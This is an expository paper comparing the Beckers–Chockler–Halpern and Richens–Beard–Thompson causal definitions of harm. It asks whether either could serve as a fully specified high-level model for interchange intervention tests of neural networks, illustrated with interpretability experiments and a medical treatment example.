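# Formal causal definitions of harm as high-level models for testing neural networks

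## Causal models and what an interchange intervention test requires

Philosophers have tried for decades to define harm, a basic notion in medicine, law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Most of their definitions rest on causation, so that an event harms a person if it causes something bad for that person, or if the person would have been better off without it. These definitions have run into counterexamples, and in 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Two groups of researchers have since tried again with causal models, which are mathematical models of cause and effect. The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern (BCH) definition compares an outcome with a default level of well-being, and the Richens–Beard–Thompson (RBT) definition compares an action with a default action. Part of the motive is practical, since automated systems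 have no informal understanding of harm, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act mentions "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

Interpretability researchers use causal models to study how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. They write down a small, readable causal model of how a network might do this, then alter the network's internal state and check whether its output changes as the causal model predicts. Much of this work concerns arithmetic, logic puzzles and relations between sentences, where nobody disputes the right answer.

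Both groups work with causal models, so a researcher might be able to use a formal definition of harm as the model against which to check a network's internal computation. A network that labels actions harmful or harmless might compute the quantities in one of the definitions, or it might reach the same labels in another way. An interchange intervention test requires a completely specified model, so whether a researcher can find out depends first on how much a definition of harm specifies.

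### Causal models and actual causes

A causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. The remaining variables get their values from factors outside the model. An assignment of values to these remaining variables is a *context*, and a model together with a context is a *setting*. The harm literature uses only models without feedback loops. In such a model, the context determines the values of all the other variables, because the equations can be solved in order and have exactly one solution.

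In a stock case from the literature on harm, a man has promised to water his neighbour's plant. The variable W is 1 if he waters the plant and 0 if he does not, and P is 1 if the plant lives and 0 if it dies. The context determines whether he remembers his promise, and therefore the value of W. The equation for the plant is P = W. If he forgets, W = 0, so P = 0.

An *intervention* replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting W to 1 in the same context changes P to 1. Setting P to 1, as when a friend swaps in a healthy plant, leaves W at 0 because W does not depend on P. The man's neglect is a *but-for cause* of the plant's death because the plant would have lived without it. The model treats omissions the same way as acts, since W = 0 is a value like any other.

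The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause stands ready. To deal with such cases, Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, loosened the test. On this definition, X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome in a given setting if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** There is another value x′, and a set of variables called the *contingency* (possibly empty), such that if X had been x′ while the contingency variables kept their actual values, the outcome would not have occurred.
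- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC2 is the main condition, and with an empty contingency it reduces to the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing also causes it.

In the standard example of a backup cause, or *preemption*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, but it passes AC2 once the modeller holds "Billy's rock hits the bottle" at its actual value, 0. This result depends on having that variable in the model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives it an equation in which Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. In a cruder model with only the two throws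 and the bottle, the modeller could hold only Billy's throw fixed, and with Billy throwing, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. Her throw alone would then not count as a cause. So the choice of variables can change a causal verdict even when everyone agrees on what happened. Halpern writes that the most one can hope to do is show that a definition is useful, and he does not claim to have proved this one right.

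Beckers and colleagues restate the three conditions to define when X = x *rather than* x′ caused one outcome *rather than* another. This contrastive form suits harm, which involves comparing how things went with how they might have gone.

AC2 poses a difficulty for the joint project because it is a condition checked by intervening on a model of the world, not an equation inside that model. Researchers must first rewrite a definition of harm as a sequence of steps with intermediate results before they can test whether a network computes harm in the way the definition prescribes.

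### An interchange intervention on three numbers

A neural network is itself a very large causal model. Its variables are its *activations*, the numbers that its units produce while processing an input, and its learned weights supply the equations. *Causal abstraction* is a relation between such a detailed model and a simpler, *high-level* one. Roughly, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into high-level terms always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory at length. There are several related versions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) reports that the field has no consensus on which version suits which situation. The version used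 in practice for neural networks relies on *interchange interventions*.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that receives three whole numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A person might add x and y first, then add z. A high-level model of this procedure has an intermediate variable S₁ = x + y and an output S₂ = S₁ + z. The hypothesis is that some location in the network, L₁, stores S₁.

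1. Choose a *base* input, say (1, 2, 3), and a *source* input, say (4, 5, 6). Left alone, the high-level model gives 6 for the base and 15 for the source.
2. In the high-level model, compute S₁ on the source: 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the high-level model on the base, but with S₁ set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, and this is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations at L₁.
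5. Run the network on the base, overwrite the activations at L₁ with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the computation proceed.
6. Compare the network's output with 12.

Other outputs would suggest that L₁ holds something else. If L₁ is not used in the calculation, the output stays at 6. If it holds only the first number, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the finished total, the output is 15. An ordinary test of the network's sums could not distinguish these possibilities, because all of them are consistent with perfect addition.

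With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the prediction holds for every pair, and a matching test succeeds for the location that stores z, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. Real networks seldom meet this standard, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the prediction. This share depends on which pairs they sample, and high accuracy on those pairs does not by itself establish an exact abstraction, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT*.

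Some pairs are also more informative than others. When base and source share the same value of S₁, the predicted output is the network's ordinary answer, so a location that has no effect on the output passes the test as easily as the right one. Geiger and colleagues therefore focused their main experiment on what they called impactful pairs, where the swap changes the output of the high-level model.

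### From hand search to learned subspaces

Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the swap in a 2020 paper. The 2021 paper turned it into a general method with three stages: writing down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, searching for an *alignment map* between its variables and parts of the network, and verifying the alignment with interchange interventions.

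Its main experiment used an artificial set of sentence pairs, full of quantifiers and negations. The task was to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. After training on the task, BERT, a language model then in wide use, got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. The high-level models computed the logical relation between a pair of matching phrases and used it to reach the final label. Since nobody expected every swap to succeed, the researchers ran all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples at each candidate location and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap came out as predicted. These groups covered a significant share of the examples for BERT at almost every position in the sentence structure, but were much smaller for the older network.

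The same experiment shows why researchers intervene even though *probing*, which trains a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations, takes less work. A network can contain information that it never uses. Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

Searching location by location is slow, and it assumes that each variable occupies its own separate group of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems with *distributed alignment search*. The paper illustrates the second problem with a toy network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs: the first computes 0.94p − 0.34q and the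 second 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1).

One hypothesis is that the first hidden unit stores p. We can test it with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model predicts "true", because swapping in p = 1 makes both inputs 1. In the network, the first unit's value on the source is 0.60 and the second unit's value on the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is "false" and the hypothesis fails. But the two units together hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, and restore the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as predicted. The high-level model was therefore correct, and the first test failed because it swapped values along the wrong axis.

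Distributed alignment search learns the rotation. The researcher picks a layer and a position in the input, and starts from an arbitrary rotation of the activations there. For each pair of base and source inputs, the procedure rotates both sets of activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the network's output and the output that the high-level model predicts for that swap. The network's weights stay frozen. The result is a *subspace*, a set of directions in the activations, which the researcher then tests. On a task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike (both matched or both mismatched), the learned subspaces gave 100% accuracy.

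The high-level model has a larger role here than in the 2021 method because it supplies the target output for each training pair. If the model doesn't define an output for a pair, that pair has no training target.

Later work has reduced the computation the search needs and applied it to larger networks. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a procedure that also learns the size of the subspace, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to answer "yes" if a price fell between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca got 85% right. The researchers wrote four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly. Two of them check the price against one or both bounds and store the result as true or false. Their accuracy under swaps matched or exceeded 85%. The other two, one built on the distance from the midpoint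 and one that stores the whole interval as a single variable, peaked at about 72%, against roughly 60% for a random rotation. Swaps therefore distinguished between models that give the same answer to every question. This matters for harm because two definitions may give the same verdict on a case while using different intermediate quantities.

Researchers still need a high-level model before they can use these techniques. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) classes the techniques as hypothesis testing, in which a researcher proposes a candidate model and then checks it. Chang and colleagues made the search about 20 times faster on a multiple-choice task, but they already had the causal model. Other work, beginning with *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), trains a network to take on the structure of a given high-level model, which also requires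 having the model in advance.

A researcher can start with a crude high-level model and improve it. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute "(A and B) or C" and began with a high-level model that contained only the final answer. One location reached an accuracy of about 78%, a middling score that is hard to interpret. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, one group consisted mostly of cases where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended on C alone. This suggested that "A and B" was a missing variable, and by repeating the procedure they recovered the full formula. However, each round still needed a precise prediction for every swap, which the known formula provided.

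### A recent test with an exact model: Llama and the calendar

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds ordinary numbers, then converts the total back into a month. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, so a natural guess had been that the model reaches its answer by moving around that circle.

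Their high-level model leaves almost nothing open. The inputs are an offset N ("six") and a concept ("August"). A lookup table turns the concept into a number K, with January as 1 and December as 12. A further variable B holds the length of the cycle: 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 24 for hours, and infinity for plain addition, which never wraps around. The sum is S = N + K. The output is the concept whose number is the remainder when B divides S. For six months after August, S = 6 + 8 = 14, the remainder is 2, and the answer is February. (A remainder of 0 has to stand for December, although the table starts at 1. Even arithmetic needs a convention here and there.)

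For each of four tasks the team drew 4,096 pairs of prompts, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly. They trained distributed alignment search on 3,584 pairs and tested it on the other 512. Three kinds of swap each had their own prediction. With "one month after July" as the base and "three months after January" as the source, swapping the starting month should give February, swapping the offset should give October, and swapping the finished answer should give April. The best results at layer 18, where the network combines its two inputs, were:

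| Task | Starting concept | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These swaps locate the inputs and the answer but do not show that the network forms the sum 14 on its way to February. To test that, Feucht and colleagues took the activations from "six months after August" and inserted them into an unrelated addition prompt. The network output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. When activations from "6 + 8 =" were inserted into months prompts, the network answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such prompts correctly without a swap. These rates are lower than the best figures in the table, but they still support an intermediate sum, because a network that moved around a circle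 of twelve months would have no 14 to transfer.

The lookup table numbered Monday as 1, but when the team inserted weekday activations into addition prompts, the sums were 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. In a different experiment, the results were cleanest with Saturday as 0. The researchers call this messy and do not claim to understand how the network numbers the days.

The weekday task could not have revealed this mismatch. Shifting every day's number by the same amount, and converting back with the same shift, changes neither the answers nor the predictions for swaps between two weekday prompts, so accuracy above 98% on those swaps was compatible with the wrong numbering. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that interchange accuracy uses only the high-level model's output under the swap. The numbering was a *free parameter*, meaning that the model needed some value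 for it but the task did not determine which. The researchers picked the obvious candidate and discovered the mismatch only because a second task, plain addition, has a fixed scale of its own.

### What a high-level model must contain

From these experiments one can read off what a researcher has to supply before an interchange intervention test can begin.

1. **A list of variables.** At least one has to lie between input and output, or there is nothing inside the network to swap. The four Alpaca models differed only in these intermediate variables.
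2. **The values each variable can take.** "Above the lower bound" is true or false, while a month's number runs from 1 to 12. A variable with no stated range gives no way to say whether two inputs agree on it.
3. **An equation for each variable.** It has to return a value for every combination of values of the variables it depends on.
4. **A rule that translates every input into variable values.** Networks receive text, and someone has to decide that "August" means 8. Given this rule and a proposal about which parts of the network go with which variables, the rest of the alignment follows from running both models on the same inputs, as Geiger and colleagues show in their theory of abstraction.
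5. **A way to read the output.** For Llama this was the single most probable next word or number. Researchers who keep only correctly answered prompts also need an answer key, which the calendar provides for months.
6. **A definite prediction for every swap.** A swap can combine an intermediate value from one input with the remaining values of another, and the equations must still return one answer.

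Arithmetic tasks meet these requirements easily, although the weekday task left one open, which went unnoticed until a second task exposed it. The requirements are harder to meet with a definition of harm. Its inputs are stories about people, there is no calendar to check its answers against, and both the BCH and RBT definitions require someone to choose a default. The sixth requirement is probably the most difficult. A swap might combine how well off a patient ended up in one story with the standard of comparison from another, and the model would have to determine whether that patient was harmed.

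## Two definitions of harm and the inputs each one needs

Both definitions grew out of an older idea in philosophy, the *counterfactual comparative account*. On this account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists it as one of the two most prominent accounts of harm. The other is the *causal account*, on which an event harms a person by causing her to be in a bad state.

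Bradley proposed replacing the notion of harm because he thought the comparative account faced counterexamples "that seem fatal" and no rival account had become widely accepted. He considered two problems very serious, preemption and failing to benefit. In preemption, a second misfortune was about to do the same damage, so the person would have been no better off without the first, and the account implies that the first did no harm. To illustrate failing to benefit, *Harm* discusses Bradley's example of a man who buys a present for a friend and then keeps it. The account counts this as a harm because the friend would have been happier with the present.

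Philosophers are still trying to repair the comparative account. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, for example, gives special weight to "relevant alternatives", the acts that bear directly on the question a situation raises. Applying this account requires identifying that question. The BCH and RBT definitions also need information beyond the facts of a case, but each needs it in a different place.

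Beckers and colleagues translate the comparative account into the language of causal models. In their version, X = x harms a person if X = x and the outcome o actually occur, setting X to some other value x′ would have led to an outcome o′, and o′ has a higher utility for her than o. This is the but-for test plus a comparison of utilities. Both formal definitions add to this account a default and a way to handle backup causes.

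### The BCH definition: a default utility

The BCH definition starts from the philosopher Thomas Bontly's version of the causal account. In his version, a person is harmed when one event rather than another causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the state that came about. Bontly did not define "causes", so Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition of actual cause. They also replace states of affairs with outcomes that have utilities, and add a default.

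Their *causal utility model* is a causal model with one special variable and two further ingredients:

- an outcome variable, O, whose values are the possible outcomes for the person;
- a utility function, u, which gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best);
- a default utility, d, which is also a number from 0 to 1.

The model has a single outcome variable, O. An action usually affects many things that matter to a person, and the modeller puts them all in O so that nobody can intervene on one part of an outcome while leaving the rest unchanged. Events that lead to the outcome are separate, ordinary variables. The utility function is normally the person's own, but it need not be. Beckers and colleagues suggest that we may want to use the parent's utility function, rather than the child's, to judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream.

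An event X = x *harms* a person in a setting if the actual outcome o and some alternative value x′ meet two conditions:

- **H1.** u(o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2.** There is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It *strictly harms* the person if a third condition also holds:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed had X been x′, with nothing else held fixed.

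H1 distinguishes harm from failing to benefit. If the friend's default is to have no present, keeping the present instead of giving it to him leaves him at the default and does not harm him. H2 handles preemption because it uses "causes" in Halpern's sense, which allows the better outcome o′ to be one that arises only under a contingency.

The definition needs H2's comparison because the default may be out of reach. Without that comparison, any event that causes an outcome below the default would count as a harm. For some diseases, surgery offers only temporary relief, so even a successful operation causes an outcome below the default of being alive and healthy. It would be odd to call the operation a harm when the patient had nothing better available.

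H3 exists because people disagree about whether an event that prevents something worse counts as harm. Suppose the actual outcome is worth 0.5. Without the event, the outcome would have been worth 0, but it would have been worth 1 if some other variable had also been held at its actual value. If the default is 1, the event harms the person but does not strictly harm her. Such cases are rare, according to Beckers and colleagues, because there must be at least three possible outcomes, and actual causation and the but-for test must give different results. The definition does not specify which of the two notions a given law or policy should use.

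Strict harm can also occur in cases where there is no harm on the comparative account. Beckers and colleagues imagine someone who must choose which of two children will live and chooses the first. Choosing the second would have been equally bad, so the choice is not harmful on the comparative account. But if we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice to the second, both children live. The choice is therefore an actual cause of the loss of the second child. H3 also holds because the alternative was no better and no worse, so the harm is strict.

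This example doesn't fit well with the rule about putting everything into O. Each child's survival looks like part of the outcome, but the argument depends on holding one child's survival fixed while the rest of the outcome changes. It seems the modeller also has to decide where the outcome begins.

### Putting a number on BCH harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. If X = x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

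max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

For each pair of alternatives x′ and o′ that passes the causal test, the amount of harm is the utility of the alternative outcome, capped at the default, minus the utility of the actual outcome, or zero if the result is negative. The harm that the event causes is the largest of these amounts, or zero if no pair passes. With an actual utility of 0.6, an alternative utility of 0.9 and a default of 0.7, the harm is 0.1. The other 0.2 lies above the default, so losing it counts only as a missed benefit. The harm is positive exactly when H1 and H2 hold. The paper drops H3 here for simplicity.

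An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the paper that contains the RBT definition, misplaces a bracket in the formula, giving max(0, min(d, u(o′) − u(o))). In the example above, this version gives a harm of 0.3 instead of 0.1. It also gives a harm of 0.1 if the actual utility is 0.8, which is above the default, so H1 fails and there should be no harm. This is surely a slip, because Richens and colleagues bracket the expression correctly when they apply it a few lines earlier. A proof at the end of the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* contains the same error. A researcher who copied the formula from either place would be testing a network for a different quantity.

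When the context is uncertain, the natural step is to weight the harm in each context by that context's probability and add up the results. An example in *Quantifying Harm* shows how much the total depends on d. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery cures the patient (utility 1) with probability 1 − p and kills her (utility 0) with probability p, where p is less than 0.5.

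- If the patient has got used to the medication, 0.5 is a reasonable default. The medication then causes no harm, and the expected harm of surgery is 0.5p.
- If she regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1. The medication now harms her whenever surgery would have worked, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p), while that of surgery is still 0.5p.

A doctor who wants to minimise harm should therefore prescribe the medication in the first case and operate in the second, although only the default has changed. (For the second case the paper itself gives 0.5 and p. Those are the expected shortfalls from the default, without the cap that its own formula imposes, but they rank the two options the same way.)

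Beckers and colleagues doubt that a plain average is always right. In their example of a driverless car, keeping to 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, so minimising expected harm favours the slower car, but most people want the faster one. They therefore allow a *weighting function* that shrinks or inflates small probabilities before the harms are added up, since people sometimes treat a tiny risk as nothing and sometimes exaggerate it. For policies that affect many people, they add a list of groups to protect, a threshold for when a group bears a disproportionate share of the harm, and a penalty for crossing the threshold, but they don't recommend values for these or for the weighting function.

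The same paper also lets the default be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift harms the child, a more expensive one benefits her, and one within the range does neither. Harm and benefit are then no longer mirror images, unlike in the comparative account and the RBT definition.

### The RBT definition: a default action

Richens and colleagues stay closer to the comparative account. They consider one agent who takes one action, A. Y represents the outcomes the action can influence, and X represents background it can't influence, such as a patient's medical history. The model also includes unobserved factors, each with a known probability distribution. The utility U(a, x, y) can depend on the action and the background as well as the outcome.

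The harm of action a, given the background x and the observed outcome y, compared with a default action ā, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

The sum runs over y*, the outcomes that might have followed the default action. If outcomes are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Use what actually happened (a, x and y) to update the probabilities of the unobserved factors.
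2. Set the action to ā, leave the unobserved factors as they are, and solve the equations for the outcome.
3. Subtract the actual utility from the utility of that outcome, and count a negative result as zero.
4. Average the results, using the updated probabilities.

Suppose the actual utility is 0.6. Given everything observed, there is a 30% chance that the default action would have led to 0.9 and a 70% chance that it would have led to 0.4. The harm is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed, so it is 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.14. Benefit minus harm is 0.05, which equals the actual utility minus the 0.55 expected from the default action.

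Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default. An agent can therefore increase expected harm and expected benefit by the same amount without changing its expected utility. The objectives that Richens and colleagues propose for harm-averse agents penalise such increases.

Steps 1 and 2 require the model's equations, because no amount of outcome data shows what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025), a different paper from the RBT one, points out that data on each treatment separately can only bound the share of people harmed. It contrasts counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which compares utility across whole populations and does not require knowing how one person's outcomes under two treatments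 are related.

The basic formula counts every effect of switching to the default action. For more complicated cases, Richens and colleagues define *path-specific harm*, which counts only the effects that travel along arrows the modeller chooses in the causal graph. In the imagined world where the agent takes the default action, every other arrow carries the same value as in the actual world. The rest of the calculation is the same.

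Their example of a badly designed drug trial shows why one might want to separate a treatment's direct benefit from its total benefit. Untreated patients get extra care, so the treatment affects recovery both through the drug and through the care that treated patients miss. The total benefit includes both effects. The direct benefit excludes the effect of the missed care, and is probably what someone asking about the drug wants to know.

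Choosing paths has much the same effect as choosing a contingency. If the modeller leaves out every arrow leading into a variable, that variable stays at its actual value, as it would in a BCH contingency. But an RBT modeller picks one set of paths and gets an answer for that set, whereas a BCH modeller doesn't have to choose, because H2 holds if any contingency yields a better outcome.

RBT harm is therefore the answer to what Richens and colleagues call a *harm query*, which specifies a causal model, a utility function, a default action and, optionally, a set of paths. The default can also be an event or a policy, including one that picks actions at random.

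### Getting from one definition to the other

With one action and one outcome, the two definitions are close relatives. Richens and colleagues show how to recover the BCH verdict from theirs:

1. Fix the context, so that nothing is uncertain and each action leads to exactly one outcome.
2. Let the utility depend on the outcome alone.
3. Compute RBT harm with every available action as the default in turn, and take the largest result.
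4. Answer "harm" if that result is above zero and the actual utility is below d.

Step 3 tests whether any alternative would have been better, which is all H2 requires when no intermediate variables are available to hold fixed. Step 4 adds H1. Capping each alternative's utility at d before subtracting also gives the amount of harm.

Conversely, the BCH definition can be made to reproduce the RBT amount, and this works more widely. *Quantifying Harm* mentions that in a fixed context one could set the default utility d to the utility of the default action. If the default action would then have led to a better outcome than the actual one, it passes the causal test as an alternative, so the BCH harm is at least the difference in utility between the two outcomes. It can't be more, because the formula caps the utility of every alternative at d. If the default action would have done no better, the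 actual outcome's utility is not below d, and both definitions give zero. The BCH amount therefore equals the RBT amount (without path restrictions) in any such context, even when the model contains intermediate variables and backup causes. So if the two definitions share a model and a utility function that depends only on outcomes, any numerical disagreement between them in a fixed context must come from the choice of default or of paths.

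Richens and colleagues go further and wrongly treat strict harm as essentially their own definition with the maximum and the threshold added. They argue that H3 implies H2, but an event that makes no difference to the outcome satisfies H3, because o″ is then the same as o, and can fail H2, because it need not cause anything. Strict harm still requires H2, including its contingencies. The choice between two children is strict harm under BCH, while the largest RBT harm over all default actions is zero, unless the modeller restricts the paths.

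### Why each side defends its default

Neither definition includes a method for choosing its defaults and utilities. Beckers and colleagues say they offer no general recipe for choosing the default d, and they call its flexibility a feature. Under their definition, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life are disagreeing about the default. Beckers and colleagues treat a dispute over a missed tumour in the same way, using the model to identify the disagreement without settling who is right. An automated system overlooks an operable tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. Her family compares this with the diagnosis a human would have made. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that only outcomes possible under its policy of using the system should count.

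In Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, the default action is like the control arm of a clinical trial. A treatment can be judged effective only in comparison with something else, such as a placebo or the current best drug. The researcher chooses that comparison, and must likewise choose the default action when judging harm. The question "Was this action harmful?" sounds complete only because the situation usually implies a comparison.

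Beckers and colleagues find this too permissive. If any action can serve as the default, they argue, there is little point in having one. They describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which is what the doctor did, and comparing an action with itself always gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is really about the drug, so the right default is no treatment, which makes the harm greater than zero. They add that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless. Their reply gives the right verdict, but it also shows that a modeller has to interpret the question before applying the definition.

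Richens and colleagues object to the default utility because they think it amounts to declaring some levels of well-being bad in themselves. A thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot has arguably harmed the winner, who is still rich. Under the BCH definition, this counts as harm only if the modeller raises the winner's default above half the jackpot, and a default that changes with each case is hard to fix in advance. However, a default utility applies to natural events as easily as to actions. A forest fire can leave someone below d, while it is less obvious what the fire's default action would be.

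I find the trial analogy partly persuasive because a harm query makes the comparison explicit. However, trial researchers publish which control they used, while people who label actions as harmful for a training set probably don't publish what they compared each action with.

Later papers use different baselines. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses the existing standard of care as the baseline. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action harms an individual if it is better on average than some other action but worse for that individual. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) classes BCH as a causal account, but the paper's own formal version measures harm against a baseline decision that turned out harmless.

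### What the modeller must supply

The table lists what a researcher would have to specify before turning either definition into a high-level model. "Fixed" means the definition specifies the item, and "free" means the researcher has to choose it.

| Input | BCH definition | RBT definition |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, their values and equations | Free | Free |
| Outcome | Fixed: a single variable, O. Free: what goes into it | Free: any variables the action can influence |
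| Utility function | Free; depends on the outcome only | Free; may also depend on the action and background |
| Default | Free: a utility level, d, or a range | Free: an action, policy or event |
| Alternatives compared | Fixed: every other value of X in the model | Fixed: the default only |
| What stays at its actual value | Fixed: any contingency may be used | Free: an optional set of paths |
| Events that prevent something worse | Free: harm or strict harm | Free: depends on the paths chosen |
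| Amount of harm in one context | Fixed: largest capped loss | Fixed: loss relative to the default |
| Probabilities of contexts | Free, when the context is uncertain | Free, as part of the model |
| Weighting of those probabilities | Free | Fixed: a plain average |
| Adding up harm to several people | Free: groups, threshold and penalty | Fixed: a plain sum |

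## Two medical treatments: one set of facts, two measures of harm

Both groups analyse the same medical example, so we can compare their definitions on the same numbers. Without treatment, half of the patients with a certain disease die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is 80% with either treatment.

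Richens and colleagues, who devised the example, write that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues agree, and both groups explain the preference by the lower harm Treatment 1 causes. But they disagree about how much harm each treatment causes. Under the RBT definition, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Under the BCH definition, the figures are 16% and 20%.

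### Eight types of patient

These figures depend on what would have happened to each patient under each option, as well as on survival rates. Richens and colleagues describe patients by three hidden factors, which might be genetic. *Robust* patients (50%) survive without treatment. *Resistant* patients (40%) don't benefit from Treatment 1. *Allergic* patients (20%) die if they take Treatment 2. The three factors are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Beckers and colleagues make a similar assumption.

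The table lists the eight resulting types. If a patient dies after a treatment, it also gives the definitions under which the treatment harmed that patient.

| Robust | Resistant | Allergic | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 24% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6% | Lives | Lives | Dies (harm: both) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 16% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
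| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4% | Lives | Lives | Dies (harm: both) |
| No | No | No | 24% | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| No | No | Yes | 6% | Dies | Lives | Dies (harm: BCH only) |
| No | Yes | No | 16% | Dies | Dies (harm: BCH only) | Lives |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% | Dies | Dies (harm: neither) | Dies (harm: BCH only) |

For the RBT figures, the default action is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Expected harm is then the share of patients who die after a treatment but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 because no type of patient fits that description. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the share of patients who are both robust and allergic.

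For the BCH figures, the default utility is that of a cured patient, and every other option counts as an alternative. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients. Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, so the harm of Treatment 1 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The remaining 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. 20% of patients also die under Treatment 2, but Beckers and colleagues count all of these deaths as harm, including the 4% that nothing could have prevented. They reason that this is a case of preemption, because the treatment killed these patients before the disease could.

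The two sets of figures therefore differ for two reasons. Comparing each treatment with all the alternatives, instead of only with no treatment, raises the figure for Treatment 1 from 0 to 0.16 and the figure for Treatment 2 from 0.10 to 0.16. Using Halpern's test of causation instead of the but-for test raises the figure for Treatment 2 by another 0.04, to 0.20. Any default utility above the utility of death produces the same labels.

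Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They argue that a doctor who wanted to avoid harm would then leave patients untreated rather than use Treatment 2, and that this conflicts with medical practice. Under their own definition, treating nobody harms at least 46% of patients, because 50% die untreated and only 4% could not have been saved.

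The objection is weaker against the decision rule Richens and colleagues actually propose, which multiplies harm by a chosen weight λ and subtracts the result from expected utility. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment beats Treatment 2 only if λ is greater than 3. Richens and colleagues would also change the default for a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1. Compared with that default, treating nobody harms the 30% of patients whom Treatment 1 would have saved.

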